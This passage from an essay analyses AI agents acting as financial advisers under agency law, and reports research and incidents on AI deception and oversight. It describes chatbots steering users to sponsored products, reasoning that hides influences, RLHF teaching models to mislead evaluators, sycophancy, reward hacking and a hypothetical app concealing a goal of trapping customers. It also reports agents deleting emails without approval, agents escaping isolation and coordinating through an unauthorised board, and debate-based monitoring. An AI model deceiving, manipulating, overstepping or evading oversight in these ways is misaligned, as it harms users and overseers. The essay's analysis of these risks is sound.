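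Some participants used a search page that put sponsored books near the top. Others used a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. In the remaining groups, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these groups was warned that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of those books. In another, the chatbot also had instructions to hide what it was doing.

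| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the average share of the books each participant identified as promoted that really were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias score zero. When the chatbot was persuading people without a warning, only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had pushed. Hiding the persuasion made it harder to detect but also less effective, so a provider that wanted to keep its influence secret would lose some sales. The hidden version still persuaded far more people than the search page.

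The warning and labels reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many participants who were shown a label did not report that the chatbot was biased. Salvi and colleagues suspect that they did not connect the word "Sponsored" with the advice they were getting. The labels did not backfire, however, as disclosure did in the dice experiments.

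Participants could then keep their book or swap it for $1. Roughly a third in each group kept it. After the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books, that share fell by about five percentage points in each group that had faced persuasion, including among people who had seen the warning and labels. Apparently some of these people found a reason to reconsider in the full explanation that they had not found in the labels.

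The computer chose the sponsored books at random, so they were as likely as any others to suit the reader. People who followed the chatbot's advice may have lost nothing, and most of those who had kept their book still wanted it after learning the truth. Ana's choice is different because fund B is worse than fund A by a calculable amount. It might be harder for an app to talk her into an inferior fund than into an unfamiliar novel, but she would also find it harder to notice her mistake. The experiment did not test financial advice or formal consent to a conflict.

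### Can a model explain its own recommendation?

Ana might ask the app, "Did you choose fund B because it pays you?" The model can answer only from its training and what the app shows it. If another part of the app had shortlisted funds that pay commission, the model could choose the best fund on the list and reply that no payment had influenced the choice. That would be false of the service as a whole, even though the model's instructions never mentioned money. The provider's contracts and system prompts would be much better evidence than the model's answer.

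Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this explanation may omit something that influenced the answer, even when it was in the model's input. Cheong and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which irrelevant patterns, such as the position of the right answers in the examples a model saw, changed its answers. The model then gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern.

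In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave models designed to reason at length multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. The study tested hints rather than commissions, and both models date from early 2025. Still, these omissions suggest that if a model's reasoning doesn't mention a commission, that is only weak evidence that the commission made no difference.

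In a more commercial trial described by So and Imas, a model calculated in its reasoning that cancelling the research programme would lift the company's income above the target and earn the chief executive his bonus. It added that the bonus should not be the main reason for the decision. Its final recommendation to the chief executive was to cancel the programme because the lead chemist had left and the work was risky. The recommendation did not mention the bonus. So and Imas acknowledge that this example alone cannot explain why the two texts differ, but someone who read only the recommendation would not have known that the bonus was part of the model's reasoning.

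Models in the experiment often mentioned the bonus, but as a business reason for making the cut. Even when the company was about to miss its target and the model was writing to the outside auditor, 41% of the explanations mentioned the bonus. An adviser who told Ana "Fund B is a good choice because it pays us 0.40%" would have disclosed the payment without presenting it as a conflict of interest. That might count as disclosure of a material fact under Section 8.06, but it would hardly help a client who did not already see why the payment mattered.

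So and Imas also found that models reporting to the chief executive were more likely to calculate how a cut would affect the bonus target. They used another language model to score this. When they reworded its instructions, this finding held up better than their findings about whether models treated the bonus as a goal or dismissed the company's long-term interests. Generic disclosures of the conflict did not eliminate the bias in the recommendations, although some changes to the prompts reduced it.

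Written reasoning can still help an investigator. A calculation of the provider's commission is a good reason to look further, though the absence of one proves much less. Cheong and colleagues cite a stronger view from 2025, that nobody should treat written reasoning as a way of seeing how a model works, because a fluent explanation may leave out the shortcuts that produced the answer.

Agents can also be wrong about what they have done. In another case that Cheong and colleagues describe, an agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a permanent file, but they were still in the text of the current session. The agent did not distinguish between the two, so its assurance was false but not a deliberate lie. Agents also predict their own costs poorly. The bill often depends on how much text a model processes, which can vary thirtyfold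 between attempts at the same programming task, and leading models tend to underestimate it. If Ana paid by usage, her agent might be unable to estimate her bill accurately even if it had no conflict.

### Winning approval without deserving it

Developers often train language models by having people compare or rate the models' answers, then making the kinds of answer people prefer more likely. This works well if people prefer good answers, but it may also reward answers that only look good.

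In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's answers to questions about long passages and its solutions to programming problems, with three to ten minutes for each. After training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model was better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems.

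If 20 of 100 proposals were harmful, an increase of that size would lead Ana to accept another 24% of the harmful ones, or about five more. Approval after the event would also be less reliable, because a convincing report may lead a client to ratify a transaction she would have rejected if she had been able to check it. But the models in the experiment had no commission to earn, and the evaluators had limited time. Wen and colleagues showed that training on approval can make errors harder to spot, but they did not show that it makes a model serve its provider at the user's expense.

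Later research has also found sycophancy in models, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. A review by So and Imas includes a 2026 finding that a longer history of interaction can make it worse. Sycophancy is a problem for consent because an agent that agrees with everything Ana says will not correct her if she thinks fund B's commission is trivial.

AI systems can also be as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour, according to a December 2023 review of 121 randomised trials cited in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026). A more recent review of eight studies also found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness. How persuasive a system is depends heavily on the provider's instructions. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people chose sponsored books more than twice as often when the chatbot had instructions to persuade them as when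 it described the books neutrally.

An agent that needs Ana's consent to a conflict has to explain the conflict and ask her to agree in the same conversation. If its provider has instructed it to get her consent, her agreement is poor evidence that the explanation was fair.

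## Do consent and ratification still work when the agent far outstrips the principal?

So far, Ana could have done everything her app does herself, given an afternoon and some help with the arithmetic. Suppose a much better version makes 2,000 small trades a day in shares, bonds and currencies, adjusts them to her tax position, and uses reasoning that a professional fund manager could not follow. The capability gap is the difference between what an agent can work out and what its principal can follow or check. There was also a gap between Ana and her human adviser, but another adviser could have checked his work in an hour.

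Software already trades faster than anyone can watch, but an agent whose investment reasoning no human expert can follow is still hypothetical. Claims about whether consent would work with such an agent are therefore inferred from the legal conditions for consent, not from observed cases.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies agency law and the economics of delegation to AI agents, using the law as a source of analogies. Under the Restatement's commentary, a program cannot "at present" be an agent, so for now any duties fall on the provider. Kolt reads "at present" as leaving room for change.

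### Which facts are material?

An agent must keep his principal informed even when he is not asking for her consent. Section 8.11 of the Restatement, as Kolt quotes it, requires him to make a reasonable effort to give her facts that he knows or should know, if he knows she would want them or if they are material to his duties to her. He must also tell her about his own breaches.

Section 8.11 and the consent rule in section 8.06 both leave the agent to pick out the material facts. If Ana's human adviser left out fund A, a court could ask another adviser whether he should have mentioned it. If each of 2,000 daily trades depends on thousands of facts, perhaps only the app can tell which facts would have changed her mind. An expert witness might be unable to show that the app's selection was skewed.

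An agent normally "should know" whatever a competent person in his position would have found out. A court could hold the app to the standard of a human adviser, but that would excuse it for missing facts it could easily have found. Comparing it with another AI system would be stricter, unless both systems tended to miss the same facts.

It is also unclear what an AI agent knows. Suppose that during training, the model in Ana's app processed a report that a company was close to bankruptcy, but the report played no part in its decision to buy the company's bonds. According to Kolt, how to uncover the knowledge in such systems and tell whether they communicate it accurately is an open scientific question. Legal writers used to avoid the problem by treating programs as simple tools. Kolt cites a 2006 comparison with a typewriter, a calculator and a fax machine, but considers this view out of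 date because AI systems can now withhold information strategically and deceive people.

Outsiders may be able to hold Ana to facts that she never learned. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, imagines an art collector whose agent buys land for her museum. The agent discovers that someone else has an unrecorded claim on the land and does not tell her. If the law attributes his knowledge to her, which lawyers call imputation, she takes the land subject to that claim. DeMott describes imputation as a legal fiction that everyone recognises as a way of assigning responsibility. If courts applied it to providers, Ana could be charged with more and more knowledge as her app improved. But imputation concerns her dealings with third parties, so the provider could not argue that she had consented to its commission just because its software knew about it.

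### A summary written by the interested party

If the app used 50 words to disclose everything that might matter about each trade, Ana would receive 100,000 words a day. At 250 words a minute, she would need nearly seven hours to read them, whether or not she understood any. If the app cut the disclosure to 500 words, she could read it in two minutes, but the app would have chosen which 0.5% of the text to keep.

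*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, makes a good case for short notices. It favours a few spoken words from a health worker, or a standard statement in the local language, over a long technical form that achieves disclosure in name only. Patients would be told that a computer analysed their data, that it works from patterns, and that they can ask for a human to review the result. Disclosure of a conflict of interest that affects thousands of trades in different ways is much harder to shorten without losing something material.

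Ana's human adviser also wrote his own notices, and he could halve the apparent cost of his commission by assuming slow growth. Anyone who understood compound interest could catch him, but someone testing the app's summary would have to work through the trades behind it.

The app may be summarising summaries from other programs. Kolt points out that AI agents can create further agents, and asks whether these should make disclosures only to the agent that created them or also to the human principal. If a second program buys Ana's bonds and reports only to the app, Ana might never learn of a payment connected with the bonds.

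### Agreeing to a type of conduct

Nobody can ask for Ana's consent 2,000 times a day, so the provider would have to rely on her advance consent to a specified, foreseeable type of act.

DeMott distinguishes a principal's consent to her agent's disloyalty from the authority she gives the agent to deal with outsiders. That authority remains in effect and can bind her to later transactions she would rather not have made, whereas consent to disloyalty has to be more specific. The distinction matters for a very capable agent because people would hire one partly to think of things they would not think of themselves.

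In one of Kolt's examples, borrowed from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user does not specify which website to use, what to sell or how to market it, so the agent has to use its discretion. The instruction might authorise a clever sales method that the user had never imagined, but it would not be consent to the provider profiting at the user's expense.

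Ana can picture "payments from funds you invest in", but she would probably not guess that "any income connected with your account" included income from buying the shares she was selling, or from charging other traders for advance notice of her orders. The provider might have expected both from the start. If her consent covered whatever the provider expected, she would be consenting to more as the capability gap grew, since the provider could always foresee more than she could. To protect her, her consent would have to cover only what someone in her position could reasonably expect.

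The agent may also change after Ana consents. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers should keep telling users about material changes, including new models and changes to an assistant's memory. If the provider installed a new model in June that was much better at finding funds that pay commission, her January consent would still describe the same type of act, but she would be exposed to much more of it.

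### Good faith that nobody can check

Good faith depends on purposes, which courts have to infer from evidence such as a person's emails and pay. They could also examine a provider's contracts and instructions. A manager's message reading "push fund B and keep quiet about the money" would prove bad faith. But a provider that sincerely believed its app was loyal, and told Ana so, could be acting in good faith even if the app was not loyal, so it could meet the legal condition without protecting her.

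Someone therefore has to be able to check the app's behaviour as well as the provider's sincerity. Monitoring is already difficult between humans, and Kolt expects AI agents to make it harder by working at superhuman speed and scale and by acting in ways people do not anticipate. He quotes the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price on the circularity of asking humans to monitor systems designed to outperform them. Kolt's claim about AI agents is a prediction, but the circularity already exists whenever people delegate a task because software does it better.

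Fear of punishment keeps some human advisers honest when nobody is watching, but a program has nothing to fear. Kolt explains that making it value money or freedom, so that fines or prison could deter it, might make things worse. The philosopher Matthew Oliver has pointed out that a program with its own money to protect would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. A program that valued its freedom might resist being switched off. The provider does have money and a reputation to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit could make it test its app more carefully, although customers will sue only over problems that somebody discovers.

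### Forgiving what one has not noticed

At 2,000 trades a day, the app would make 500,000 in a year of 250 trading days. If disloyalty cost Ana a tenth of a cent on each, she would lose $500 a year, as much as fund B's higher fee cost her in the first year, though no single trade would look wrong. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* addresses harmful patterns that users cannot observe, and would require developers to monitor for them and act on what they find.

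Ana cannot ratify a breach like this until she knows about it. The provider could not avoid this by asking her to tick a box each December approving the year's trades. DeMott explains that while an agency lasts, a release does not cover breaches the principal doesn't know about, because the agent should have disclosed them. DeMott cites Merrill Lynch v. Cheng, a 1990 federal appeals case in which a broker's duty of disclosure included telling the client that he could reject purchases he had not authorised.

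A wider capability gap should therefore make it harder for the provider to rely on Ana's approval, provided courts keep the exceptions narrow. Under one exception, a principal who approves while knowing she is missing facts may have accepted the risk. Anyone who uses a far more capable agent knows that she is missing facts, so if that general knowledge were enough, section 4.06 would protect hardly any of these users. The exception for a principal who "does not wish to know" could defeat the consent rule in the same way, because Ana will certainly not want to hear about 500,000 trades. But she could decline the details of ordinary trading without declining to hear that some of it was disloyal. Courts could preserve this distinction by asking whether she had a specific clue to the conflict, rather than just a general sense that the app was more capable than she was.

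Even if courts got this right, Ana would benefit only if she found out that she had a good claim.

### Three conflicts in one app

How much of this matters depends on the kind of conflict. Suppose first that the app's trading is still complicated but the conflict is simple. The app keeps $40,000 of Ana's money in fund B, which pays the provider 0.40% a year. The app could tell her, "Fund B pays my provider $160 a year for your money. Fund A is similar, costs you $200 a year less and pays my provider nothing."

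Ana can understand this without understanding the trades. She can refuse the payment and keep the app, or tell it never to use a fund that pays its provider. An auditor can compare the provider's contracts with her account. If Ana discovers the payment a year later, she will know what she is being asked to forgive. Erickson thinks conflicts between users and advertisers are likely when users are unaware of an assistant's incentives, and a short message would tell Ana about those incentives.

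Priceline's "Name Your Own Price" service had a simple conflict of this kind. According to DeMott, customers bid for a hotel room and Priceline searched its private inventory. The company accepted a bid only if it could get the room for less, then kept the difference on top of its disclosed fee. Customers later sued, arguing that Priceline was their travel agent and should have told them it kept the difference. They could easily have understood a one-sentence disclosure of that fact, even though they could not have followed the search.

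Ana's consent to fund B's payment would not screen out every bad arrangement. The app might tell her that fund B fits so well with her other investments that it earns her an extra $1,000 a year, and she could not check this. But she would know that the app gained if she believed it, and she would know what she was permitting.

Now suppose the conflict is complicated too. The provider serves two million customers and often sells one customer's investments to another. Some customers pay higher fees than others, and trading firms pay the provider rebates that depend on the whole day's orders. Whether the provider gains from selling Ana's bond cheaply depends on the buyer and on everything else the app does that day. Perhaps only the app can work this out, in which case the provider's managers could not explain the conflict to her either.

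The American Law Institute's Section 8.06 requires an agent who acts on both sides of a transaction to tell each principal that it acts for the other, and to disclose "all other facts" that would reasonably affect her judgment. An estate agent could make those disclosures for the sale of one house, but Ana's app would have to make them for thousands of bonds, with a different incentive each time.

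It could tell her, "We sometimes act for both buyer and seller, and we earn more from some trades than from others." This is true but gives her no idea of the size of the problem. "These arrangements earned us $620 from your account last year" is better. But the $620 might have come from rebates that cost her nothing, or from poor prices that cost her $3,000. Her consent would be close to an open-ended waiver. Her consent would mean more if the provider changed the conflict into one it could explain, as the SEC expects of human advisers.

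Finally, suppose that nobody pays the provider anything, but the app has acquired a goal of its own. During training, the developer rewarded versions of the app that kept their customers, and the app learned to put people's savings into arrangements so intricate that leaving is expensive and no other adviser can take over. When Ana asks whether it has a conflict of interest, it answers no. It may be unable to report the tendency, or it may be concealing it, but a loyal app would give the same answer.

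This example is invented, but some evidence supports parts of it. Kolt describes the evidence that current agents pursue interests of their own as limited but growing. He also cites research by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who found that more capable agents often exploited flaws in the reward their designers had specified, scoring higher than less capable agents on that reward but lower by the designers' true standard. The claim that an agent far more capable than its users would develop such a goal and also hide it from its provider's tests goes beyond this evidence and so far rests only on argument.

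If it did, Ana's consent would have almost no force. Nobody would have told her the material fact or described the type of conduct, even though the provider might have acted in good faith. She could not ratify conduct she had not noticed. By telling the app to manage her money as it thought best, she authorized it to trade, but she did not agree to let it trap her.

A provider that had skipped reasonable testing could not rely on Ana's consent anyway. Kolt observes that AI agents often do harm because they lack competence, where a human agent would have lacked the right motive. If no test would have revealed the tendency, a court might likewise treat it as a product defect rather than as disloyalty. Ana's consent would then hardly matter, because nobody knew to ask for it.

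### Patients consent to surgery they cannot evaluate

A patient can validly consent to a heart valve replacement without being able to judge the surgeon's technique, because she knows what she is permitting. Ana can likewise let the app trade for her and consent to fund B's payment, which is far easier to understand than the trading.

A patient who agrees to an operation does not thereby consent to the surgeon's conflicts of interest, such as a $2,000 payment from the manufacturer for every valve he fits. She also relies on people who can judge surgeons, such as the colleagues who watch him work, the hospital that counts his patients' deaths and the board that licenses him. The right to human review in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* would offer similar protection as long as human doctors could understand the AI's diagnosis.

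If no expert could follow Ana's app, people could judge it only by its results. Results can show that an agent is skilful but not that it is loyal, because a skilful agent can earn a client 7% a year while secretly diverting another 1% to someone else. Anyone who compares the app with surgery is then assuming that the app is loyal.

### Checking can be easier than devising

An answer can be easier to check than to find. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 does. Ana might never have found fund A, but once she sees it she can tell that 0.10% is less than 0.60%. An auditor can check whether the provider received a payment and whether Ana bought at the market price. These checks work however clever the app is, as long as the records come from somebody else, such as the fund or the bank.

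It is much harder to check that the app did not pass over something better, because the auditor would have to search through the alternatives, which is the work Ana hired the app to do. Kolt notes that there may be no information or standard by which the client, or anyone else, could tell whether an investment adviser's decision is sound.

Checking a sample would save effort. If one in 100 of the app's trades is disloyal, an auditor who examines 300 at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one disloyal trade. If he recognises only one in five of the disloyal trades he sees, his chance of catching any falls to about 45%. If the app chooses which 300 he sees, that chance may fall to zero. Kolt considers using other AI agents as monitors. They could examine far more trades, but he warns that they are susceptible to the same risks, so Ana would also have to ask whether the monitor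 was loyal.

### A capable agent may explain better

A very capable agent might explain a conflict better than any human adviser. It could express fund B's fee as months of Ana's rent, answer her questions at any hour, and notice if she had confused a yearly cost with a one-time payment. It could even help her understand the trades between customers by showing her ten of last year's sales, each with the price she got and the price she would have got without the conflict. Many clients now receive only a form, so this could be a large improvement.

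An app that can choose an example to make Ana see the cost can also choose one to make it seem trivial. Today's chatbots already persuade more people when instructed to. A far more capable agent might be able to make people feel that they understood whenever that suited the provider, though this is an argument rather than an empirical finding. If it could, Ana's confidence that she had understood would be poor evidence that she had.

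An agent's skill at explaining helps Ana most when the agent gains nothing from her answer, or when someone else can check its explanation against the facts. Someone else can easily check what the app tells her about Fund B's payment. Nobody else can check what it tells her about its hidden goal of keeping her as a customer, and the app gains from her answer. It cannot explain that goal to her if it is unable to report it. If it is concealing the goal, she would be safer with an app that was worse at explaining.

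## What could protect a principal who cannot understand the disclosure?

If Ana cannot use a disclosure, her consent will not protect her from bad arrangements, so she needs another safeguard. A law could forbid the conflict. Someone who understands the conflict could advise her, or she could agree to so little that a mistake would do little harm. The app's developers could also try to build loyalty into it.

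### Forbidding the conflict

If a provider is barred from profiting from fund B, it has no conflict of interest in that fund to disclose, so Ana doesn't need to understand a disclosure. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue for something close to this in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief. In their view, disclosure works only for consumers who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it and can go elsewhere if they dislike the terms. AI agents make matters worse because a user may never see the options her agent rejected. She may also have let it accept a website's terms and conditions without asking her, so Ana's agent could click "I agree" on a disclosure she never saw.

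The brief calls on Congress to make developers and deployers fiduciaries when their agents act with a user's authority, starting with fields such as finance and health care. Genasci Smith and her colleagues think agency law requires direct control over the agent's actions, so they doubt that judges would do this without a statute. They may be too pessimistic, since the Restatement requires only that the principal can give instructions, which Ana can do by typing. But a statute would settle the question without a test case.

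They propose four obligations for providers. Providers would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees. They would be barred from letting the agent steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine the user's interests. They could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. In sensitive fields such as finance, they would also need the user's consent before the agent took certain high-stakes actions.

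Of these, only the ban on steering protects Ana without relying on her to understand anything. The duty to disclose referral fees would give her more notices she cannot use. It would be just as hard for her to give informed consent to other uses of her data because, as the brief warns, an agent can infer illness or financial distress from information it gathered for unrelated tasks. Asking for her consent before each big transaction might stop a mistake, such as an order for $400,000 of shares instead of $40,000, but it would not help her see that fund B was a bad choice.

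The ban also needs an enforcer. Genasci Smith and colleagues do not expect private lawsuits to be enough, because users cannot see this kind of steering and each user loses little. They want providers to report serious incidents to the FTC, including unauthorised actions and financial damage. But a provider can report only the incidents it notices, and a loss of a tenth of a cent on each trade would not look like one.

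### A duty that nobody can waive

The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a bill released for comment in June 2026, covers software that a user authorises to act for her on large online platforms. The bill would forbid such an agent to manage her affairs in a way that benefits the agent to her detriment, causes her reasonably foreseeable harm, or departs from her directions or reasonable expectations. Neither a contract nor "any form of user consent" could waive these duties, so the agent would still owe them to a user who signed a form permitting a harmful commission.

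This reverses the approach of agency law. Section 8.02 of the Restatement forbids any material benefit from a third party, even a harmless one, unless the principal consents. Warner's draft would let a provider keep a harmless payment without the principal's consent, but would forbid a harmful one even if she agreed. Whether a payment was allowed would therefore depend on whether it harmed her. Fund B costs Ana $200 a year more than fund A on her $40,000, which looks like a clear detriment. But if, as the app might claim, fund B also fitted her other investments well enough to earn her an extra $1,000, there would be no detriment. The FTC, which would enforce the Act, would have to work out whether that was true, and it is much better equipped to do so than Ana is.

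The draft has some gaps. It defines the agent as software and calls the company behind it the provider. Fund B pays the provider, and software cannot benefit from anything, so the ban on benefiting the agent might never apply if read literally. A court would probably read it more sensibly, and the ban on foreseeable harm would cover most of the same conduct. The Act also applies only to platforms with more than 50 million monthly American customers or subscribers, so an app that bought fund B through a smaller broker would probably fall outside it.

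The draft could cover an app with a harmful goal that its developers never intended. A provider must take reasonable measures to keep its agents within their duties, and the FTC can hold it responsible for a pattern of violations without proving that anyone at the company acted in bad faith. In setting a fine, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation, so a company with two million customers could face a large fine.

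Someone still has to find the violations. Independent bodies could certify agents, and the law would presume that a certified agent complied unless someone proved otherwise. The FTC could not recognise a certifier that got most of its revenue from one provider, but it could recognise one that got a third of its revenue from each of three providers, even though that certifier would have good reason not to upset them. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, also warns that verifying an agent's continued loyalty is a very hard technical problem, and that even a willing provider may not fully control what its agent does.

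Warner has since introduced the draft bill as the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), S. 5051, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 21 July. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, the introduced version keeps the duties non-waivable but does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

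They would do so in a different Congress. Warner's party, the Democrats, won both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. Other proposals address different problems. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, has announced a bill to make technology firms liable for attacks by their AI agents (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). That might compensate the victim of an attack, but it would do little for a customer whose agent quietly bought her the wrong fund.

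### When the conflict pays the bills

Before there were AI agents, the legal scholars Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed that online platforms should owe their users fiduciary duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen criticized the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). The directors of a company like Facebook already owe duties to its stockholders, and the company makes its money from advertising based on what users do. Khan and Pozen doubted that such a company could put users first when its business often works against their interests. They also feared that the fiduciary label would distract lawmakers from more far-reaching reforms.

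Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, answer that directors must pursue stockholders' interests within the law. If a statute created duties to users, breaking it would bring fines and damage the company's reputation, which would hurt stockholders too. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that firms in health care and finance already manage duties to patients and clients alongside those to shareholders, and that the duties to patients and clients sometimes prevail.

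This is a good answer on the law, since nobody expects directors to break other laws for their stockholders, but it is less convincing about money. If Ana's provider earned $160 a year from fund B for each of two million customers, it would receive $320 million a year. A company that cared only about profit and had a one in ten chance of being caught would keep the payments unless it expected a fine of more than $3.2 billion, or $1,600 per customer. The chance of being caught might well be lower, because users can't see the steering.

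A duty is more likely to work if it changes how the company makes money. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the AI AGENT Act's duties to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees. In Ana's case, this could leave everyone except fund B no worse off. Fund B costs her $200 a year more than fund A and pays the provider $160 of that. If she used fund A and paid the provider $160 directly, the provider would earn the same and she would save $40. A flat $160 would be far too much for someone with $1,000 invested, but a fee of 0.40% of the balance would cost that customer only $4. Khan and Pozen's objection is much stronger against a duty that leaves the old source of income in place.

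### Asking somebody who understands

If the conflict remains, Ana can seek independent advice. The rules for lawyers who do business with their clients already rely on such advice, but Ana may not want to pay $500 for advice about a fund that costs her an extra $200 a year.

An app makes it easier to share the cost. Its two million customers use the same software, and the provider has the same contracts behind all their accounts, so one investigation could serve everybody. Charging each of them 50 cents would raise $1 million for it. If a regulator or a customers' association could order the work and publish the result, Ana would not even have to realise that she needed advice. But the investigation would work only if the investigators could understand the app's trades, and they might not be able to.

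Ana could also ask a second AI system, though how much this helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the app. In the earlier example of 100 proposals, of which 20 were harmful, a client who could not tell them apart approved 90, and 20% of those were harmful. If Ana followed a second system that rejected 16 of the 20 harmful proposals and wrongly rejected eight of the harmless ones, only about 5% of her approvals would be harmful. If the second system instead missed half of the harmful proposals because it had the same blind spot as the app, and caught 80% of the rest, it would let 12 through, and 14% of her approvals would be harmful.

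The second system might explain the first one's proposals, or it might try to prove them wrong. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the latter approach, called debate, as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, each attacking the other's claims, and a weaker judge decides who is right. The judge does not have to work out the whole answer. If one system says that fund B is worth its fee because it holds safer shares, the other can reply that fund A holds the same shares and produce both lists, which Ana can compare. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

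In an encouraging early experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models debated questions about short stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. The figures for AI judges were 76% and 48%. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, for instance by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. This helped the judges choose correctly, which suggests that persuasive skill is less dangerous when both sides have it.

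Those judges could have understood the story if they had been given it, but Ana could have every record of the app's trades and still not follow them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on tasks where both had the same information. Both experiments used models that are now old. Newer models might debate better, but the gap in ability between them and their judges might also be wider.

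In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens as the gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system grows. They measured the gap in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings, on which a player who is 400 points stronger should score about 91% against the weaker one. They had models of different abilities play games in which one side tried to catch or outwit the other, and fitted curves to the results. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if trusted models checked a stronger model, which could help to check an even stronger one if it passed. With a total gap of 400 points, the chance of success was 52% for debate, 13.5% for a bluffing game called Mafia, 10% for finding flaws deliberately hidden in code and 9% for a war game. The chances fell further when the supervised system was stronger.

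These figures come from fitted curves for four games, so they don't estimate the odds of catching a disloyal investment app. Debate did far better than the other methods, but it still failed nearly half the time at a gap that a much more capable agent could easily exceed. Debate would help Ana when the dispute depends on something she can check against a bank record, but much less when she has to decide which of two sophisticated theories of the bond market is right.

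She also has to know whether the second system is loyal. If the app's provider supplies it, it may share the app's training and serve the provider's interests. Agents that are supposed to work separately may also cooperate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More than 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, according to the investigation that Davis Wright Tremaine summarises. Those agents were not supposed to be checking one another, so the incident is only indirect evidence about AI monitors, but it is a good reason not to use two copies of one model as adviser and monitor.

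Testing the second system on cases where people already know the answer is better than adding a third system to check it, which would raise the same question again. A regulator could invent 50 funds, 20 of which charge a higher fee and secretly pay the provider, and count how many of those 20 the system reported. This would work even if the regulator did not understand the system, as long as the system could not tell the invented funds from real ones. The regulator would learn little from the test about conflicts it had not thought of.

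### Agreeing to less

Ana can also limit how much she could lose by consenting. Suppose she lets the app place no more than $10,000 in funds that pay its provider, for one year only. Even if she has completely misunderstood the arrangement, fund B's higher fee will cost her only about $50. If the permission renewed automatically for 20 years, the higher fee would cost her about $2,400. The permission should therefore lapse unless she actively renews it, and the app should then move the money out of fund B without being asked. If the expiry date only gave her another box to tick, she would soon tick it out of habit.

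Limits work only if the agent cannot ignore them. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a security researcher at Meta who told her agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails from her inbox anyway. They also cite a UK AI Security Institute report from August 2026, in which agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases. Limits are safer when someone other than the agent enforces them. At present an agent often logs in with its user's own details, so Ana's bank cannot tell the agent from Ana and cannot refuse a request that goes beyond what she allowed. The brief recommends short-lived digital credentials that show the bank whose agent it is, which company controls it and what it may do. If Ana's permission stopped at $10,000, the bank could reject an order for $10,001.

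Warner's draft likewise requires an agent's authority to be limited in scope and revocable. An agent could not hand its authority to another company's AI system without the user's specific permission, and that system would owe the user the same duties. This would make it harder for an app to avoid its obligations by passing the work to another system.

Revoking permission stops later acts but does not undo earlier ones. The Loyal Agents' *Agent Fiduciary Contract v0.2*, a model contract between users and AI agent providers, gives the provider 60 seconds to cut off access once the user withdraws permission. An app that makes 2,000 trades in a six-and-a-half-hour trading day could make about five more in that time. Those are a minor problem compared with the trades it has already made. Ana can sell fund B tomorrow, though she may owe tax on the gain, but withdrawing permission will not bring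 back a bond that the app sold too cheaply last March.

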